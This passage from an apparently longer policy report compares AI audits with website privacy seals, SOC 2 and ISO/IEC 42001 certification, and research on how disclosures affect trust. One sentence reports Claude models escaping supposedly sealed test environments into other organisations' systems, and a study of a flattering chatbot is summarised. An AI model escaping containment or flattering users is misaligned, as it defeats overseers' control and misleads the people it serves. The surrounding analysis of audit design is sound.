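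Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, in which the people most eager for a deal are the ones the other side should most want to avoid. A dubious website could gain a lot from a seal if TRUSTe was willing to sell it one, while an honest site with a good name gained little. TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year and relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves. According to a fact sheet Edelman cites, it had revoked only two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and decided that none required a member to change anything.

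This was profitable because visitors read too much into the seal. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules, but many people took the seal as a general sign of honesty. Edelman suggests that early members such as Microsoft gave the seal a good reputation that worse sites could later exploit. He found no untrustworthy sites among TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998, but by January 2006, 3.4% of its 1,554 members were untrustworthy. He judged past members by their later behaviour, so the trend is approximate.

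TRUSTe (2006) disputed an earlier version of the study. It said about 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and every successful applicant had to make changes first. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, as he disclosed, and SiteAdvisor's tests didn't match TRUSTe's rules. But TRUSTe's defence looked weaker in 2014, when it settled Federal Trade Commission allegations that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it claimed to carry out.

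The rival BBBOnLine seal required more detailed checks, and its members appeared more trustworthy than average, but the difference wasn't statistically significant because only three of them were bad sites. Its slow approval process produced a backlog, and it had issued only 631 certificates, while the lenient seal had several times as many members. BBBOnLine eventually closed to new applicants.

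AI audits could develop in the same way if they remain voluntary and developers can choose among auditors. Under California's voluntary scheme, the developers that most need a reassuring certificate might be the most eager to apply. Compulsory audits like those in Illinois avoid this problem. Frontier developers are also few enough for journalists to examine each one, which nobody could do for half a million websites. Adverse selection is more likely among the many smaller companies that sell products built on frontier models.

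### What business customers ask for

Companies that buy software already use outside assurance, mostly to protect their data. In the United States, they commonly use the SOC 2 report, which an accounting firm writes under criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the supplier can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers whether the supplier had designed suitable controls on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often six months or a year.

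A bank's security team can learn a lot from a Type 2 report because it lists the auditor's tests and the failures they found. It might show, for example, that two of 25 sampled former employees still had working passwords a month after leaving. The bank can then ask the supplier to fix the problem or decide that it doesn't affect the bank. The report also lists the precautions that the customer has to take, since the supplier's controls won't protect a bank whose employees all share one password. Both OpenAI and Anthropic provide SOC 2 reports to business customers.

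The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, deals with AI more directly. It requires an organisation to have a system for managing AI, which means assigning responsibilities, assessing risks and effects on people, monitoring results and correcting faults. An outside body can certify the organisation for three years, with yearly checks. Schellman, Avani Desai's firm, certified Anthropic in January 2025.

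Neither document was designed for the kind of promise this report has been following:

| What a bank might want to know | SOC 2 Type 2 | ISO/IEC 42001 | Audit of safety commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the supplier control access to our data last year? | Usually | Only indirectly | Only if it promised to |
| Does it have a process for assessing AI risks? | Not in any depth | Yes | Possibly |
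| Did it test each model for hacking ability before staff used it? | Only if the report lists this as a control | Only if the company's procedures require it and the auditor checked | Yes, if it promised to |
| Can we safely connect the model to our payment system? | No | No | No, though its test results may help |

The scope of a report matters as much as its type. A SOC 2 report on the platform that serves customers may leave out the computers the developer uses to train and test new models, where many of the most dangerous failures could begin. ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation set its own objectives and decide which risks it can accept, within the standard's requirements. An auditor could therefore confirm that a developer follows its process for assessing dangerous models without deciding whether the models are too dangerous to release. Anthropic had been certified under the standard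 for more than a year when Claude models got out of supposedly sealed test environments and into other organisations' systems.

A careful buyer can work around these limits by asking for the full report, checking which dates and systems it covers, and asking about anything missing. Other buyers may want the certificate mainly because their purchasing rules require one. If something goes wrong, the manager who chose the supplier can point to the certificate, so it reassures the manager about blame but may not make the bank any safer.

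### Bad news, and good news that proves wrong

The best evidence that candidly reporting a fault can increase trust comes from medicine. Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) showed descriptions of a COVID-19 vaccine to more than 13,000 people in the United States and Denmark. Clear information about its drawbacks made people less willing to take the vaccine but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't make people more willing to take it, and it lowered their trust.

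If the same pattern holds for AI, an adverse report could make people warier of a model but more trusting of the auditor, and perhaps of a developer that let the auditor publish it. Readers might respond this way to METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk reports. But the health authorities were describing someone else's vaccine, whereas a developer that publishes an adverse audit is admitting its own failure. Readers could credit the developer's honesty and still decide not to rely on its next promise.

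Warnings about an AI system have a modest effect on trust. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to flatter them. Some saw a label that disclosed the flattery or its possible effects. These labels reduced moral trust in the chatbot by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and trust in its performance by 0.11. A drop of 0.18 means the average person who saw the label had less moral trust in the chatbot than about 57% of those who saw none. The labels had limited effect on whether the chatbot's advice swayed people, so someone who tells a pollster that an adverse audit has lowered her trust may keep using the product as before.

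A failure after a favourable report probably does more damage. In the robo-advisor experiment, participants later learned whether their investment had succeeded, and the outcome affected their trust far more than the certificate had. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels that mark AI-generated images, found that people's trust in the labels was fragile once some of them turned out to be wrong. A reader who sees one developer fail after a favourable report can't easily tell whether the auditor was careless or unlucky, because even a strict audit of the kind described earlier, which leaves a reader 94% confident, should be wrong about six times in a hundred.

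One failure may also damage confidence in the auditor's other reports. Chaney and Philipich (2002) found that the share prices of Arthur Andersen's other clients fell after the firm admitted destroying documents about Enron, which suggested that investors doubted all of its audits. Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008) argued that other news affecting those companies explained much of the fall. METR has reviewed several of the largest AI developers. If Chaney and Philipich are right about how investors reacted, a serious mistake in one of METR's reviews could cast doubt on its sound findings about the other developers.

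After a failure, certifiers sometimes protect themselves by deciding that the certificate no longer applied. In September 2013 the American retailer Target was certified under the payment card industry's security standard, and within three months hackers had stolen the details of about 40 million cards. A Visa executive had said in 2009 that no company had yet been found to comply with the standard at the time of a breach. That may have been true, since a company's security can get worse the day after an inspection. But if every breach cancels the certificate retroactively, no breach can show that the certificate was wrong, and customers learn nothing from it. AI auditors can't use this excuse so easily if they state in advance which changes would void a report.

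### How much trust to aim for

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, that the aim should be well-placed trust, which people give to those who deserve it and withhold from those who don't. On this view, a developer that sets out to reassure the public has the wrong goal, because a reassuring report makes people worse off if the safeguards are poor. Michael Power had argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits can become rituals that produce comfort while organisations rearrange themselves to be easy to audit. Developers have a commercial reason to want the public reassured, and Financial Express argues that trust can't rest only on the assurances of the people selling the systems.

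But people can also trust too little. Suppose a hospital could use an AI system to catch dangerous drug combinations, but turns it down because nobody can tell whether the developer keeps its promises about patient records. If the developer does keep them, patients suffer because of a doubt that an auditor could have removed. Brundage and colleagues argue that uncertainty about which systems deserve trust can discourage useful deployments and make dangerous ones more likely. Justified confidence also benefits people who never use the system, because they can worry less about a danger that somebody competent has checked.

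O'Neill's argument is compatible with this kind of confidence, which depends on the evidence being good, but it is a reason not to judge an audit by how much trust it produces. If a developer surveys its customers before and after an audit and finds that trust has risen by ten points, it can't tell from that result whether the rise was deserved.

A better test would give similar groups of readers different reports on the same promise. In the earlier example, someone who started 70% confident should have reached 79% after a favourable report from a shallow audit and 94% after one from a strict audit. If both groups ended up 90% confident, the shallow report would have reassured people more than its evidence justified, and its auditor should rewrite it.
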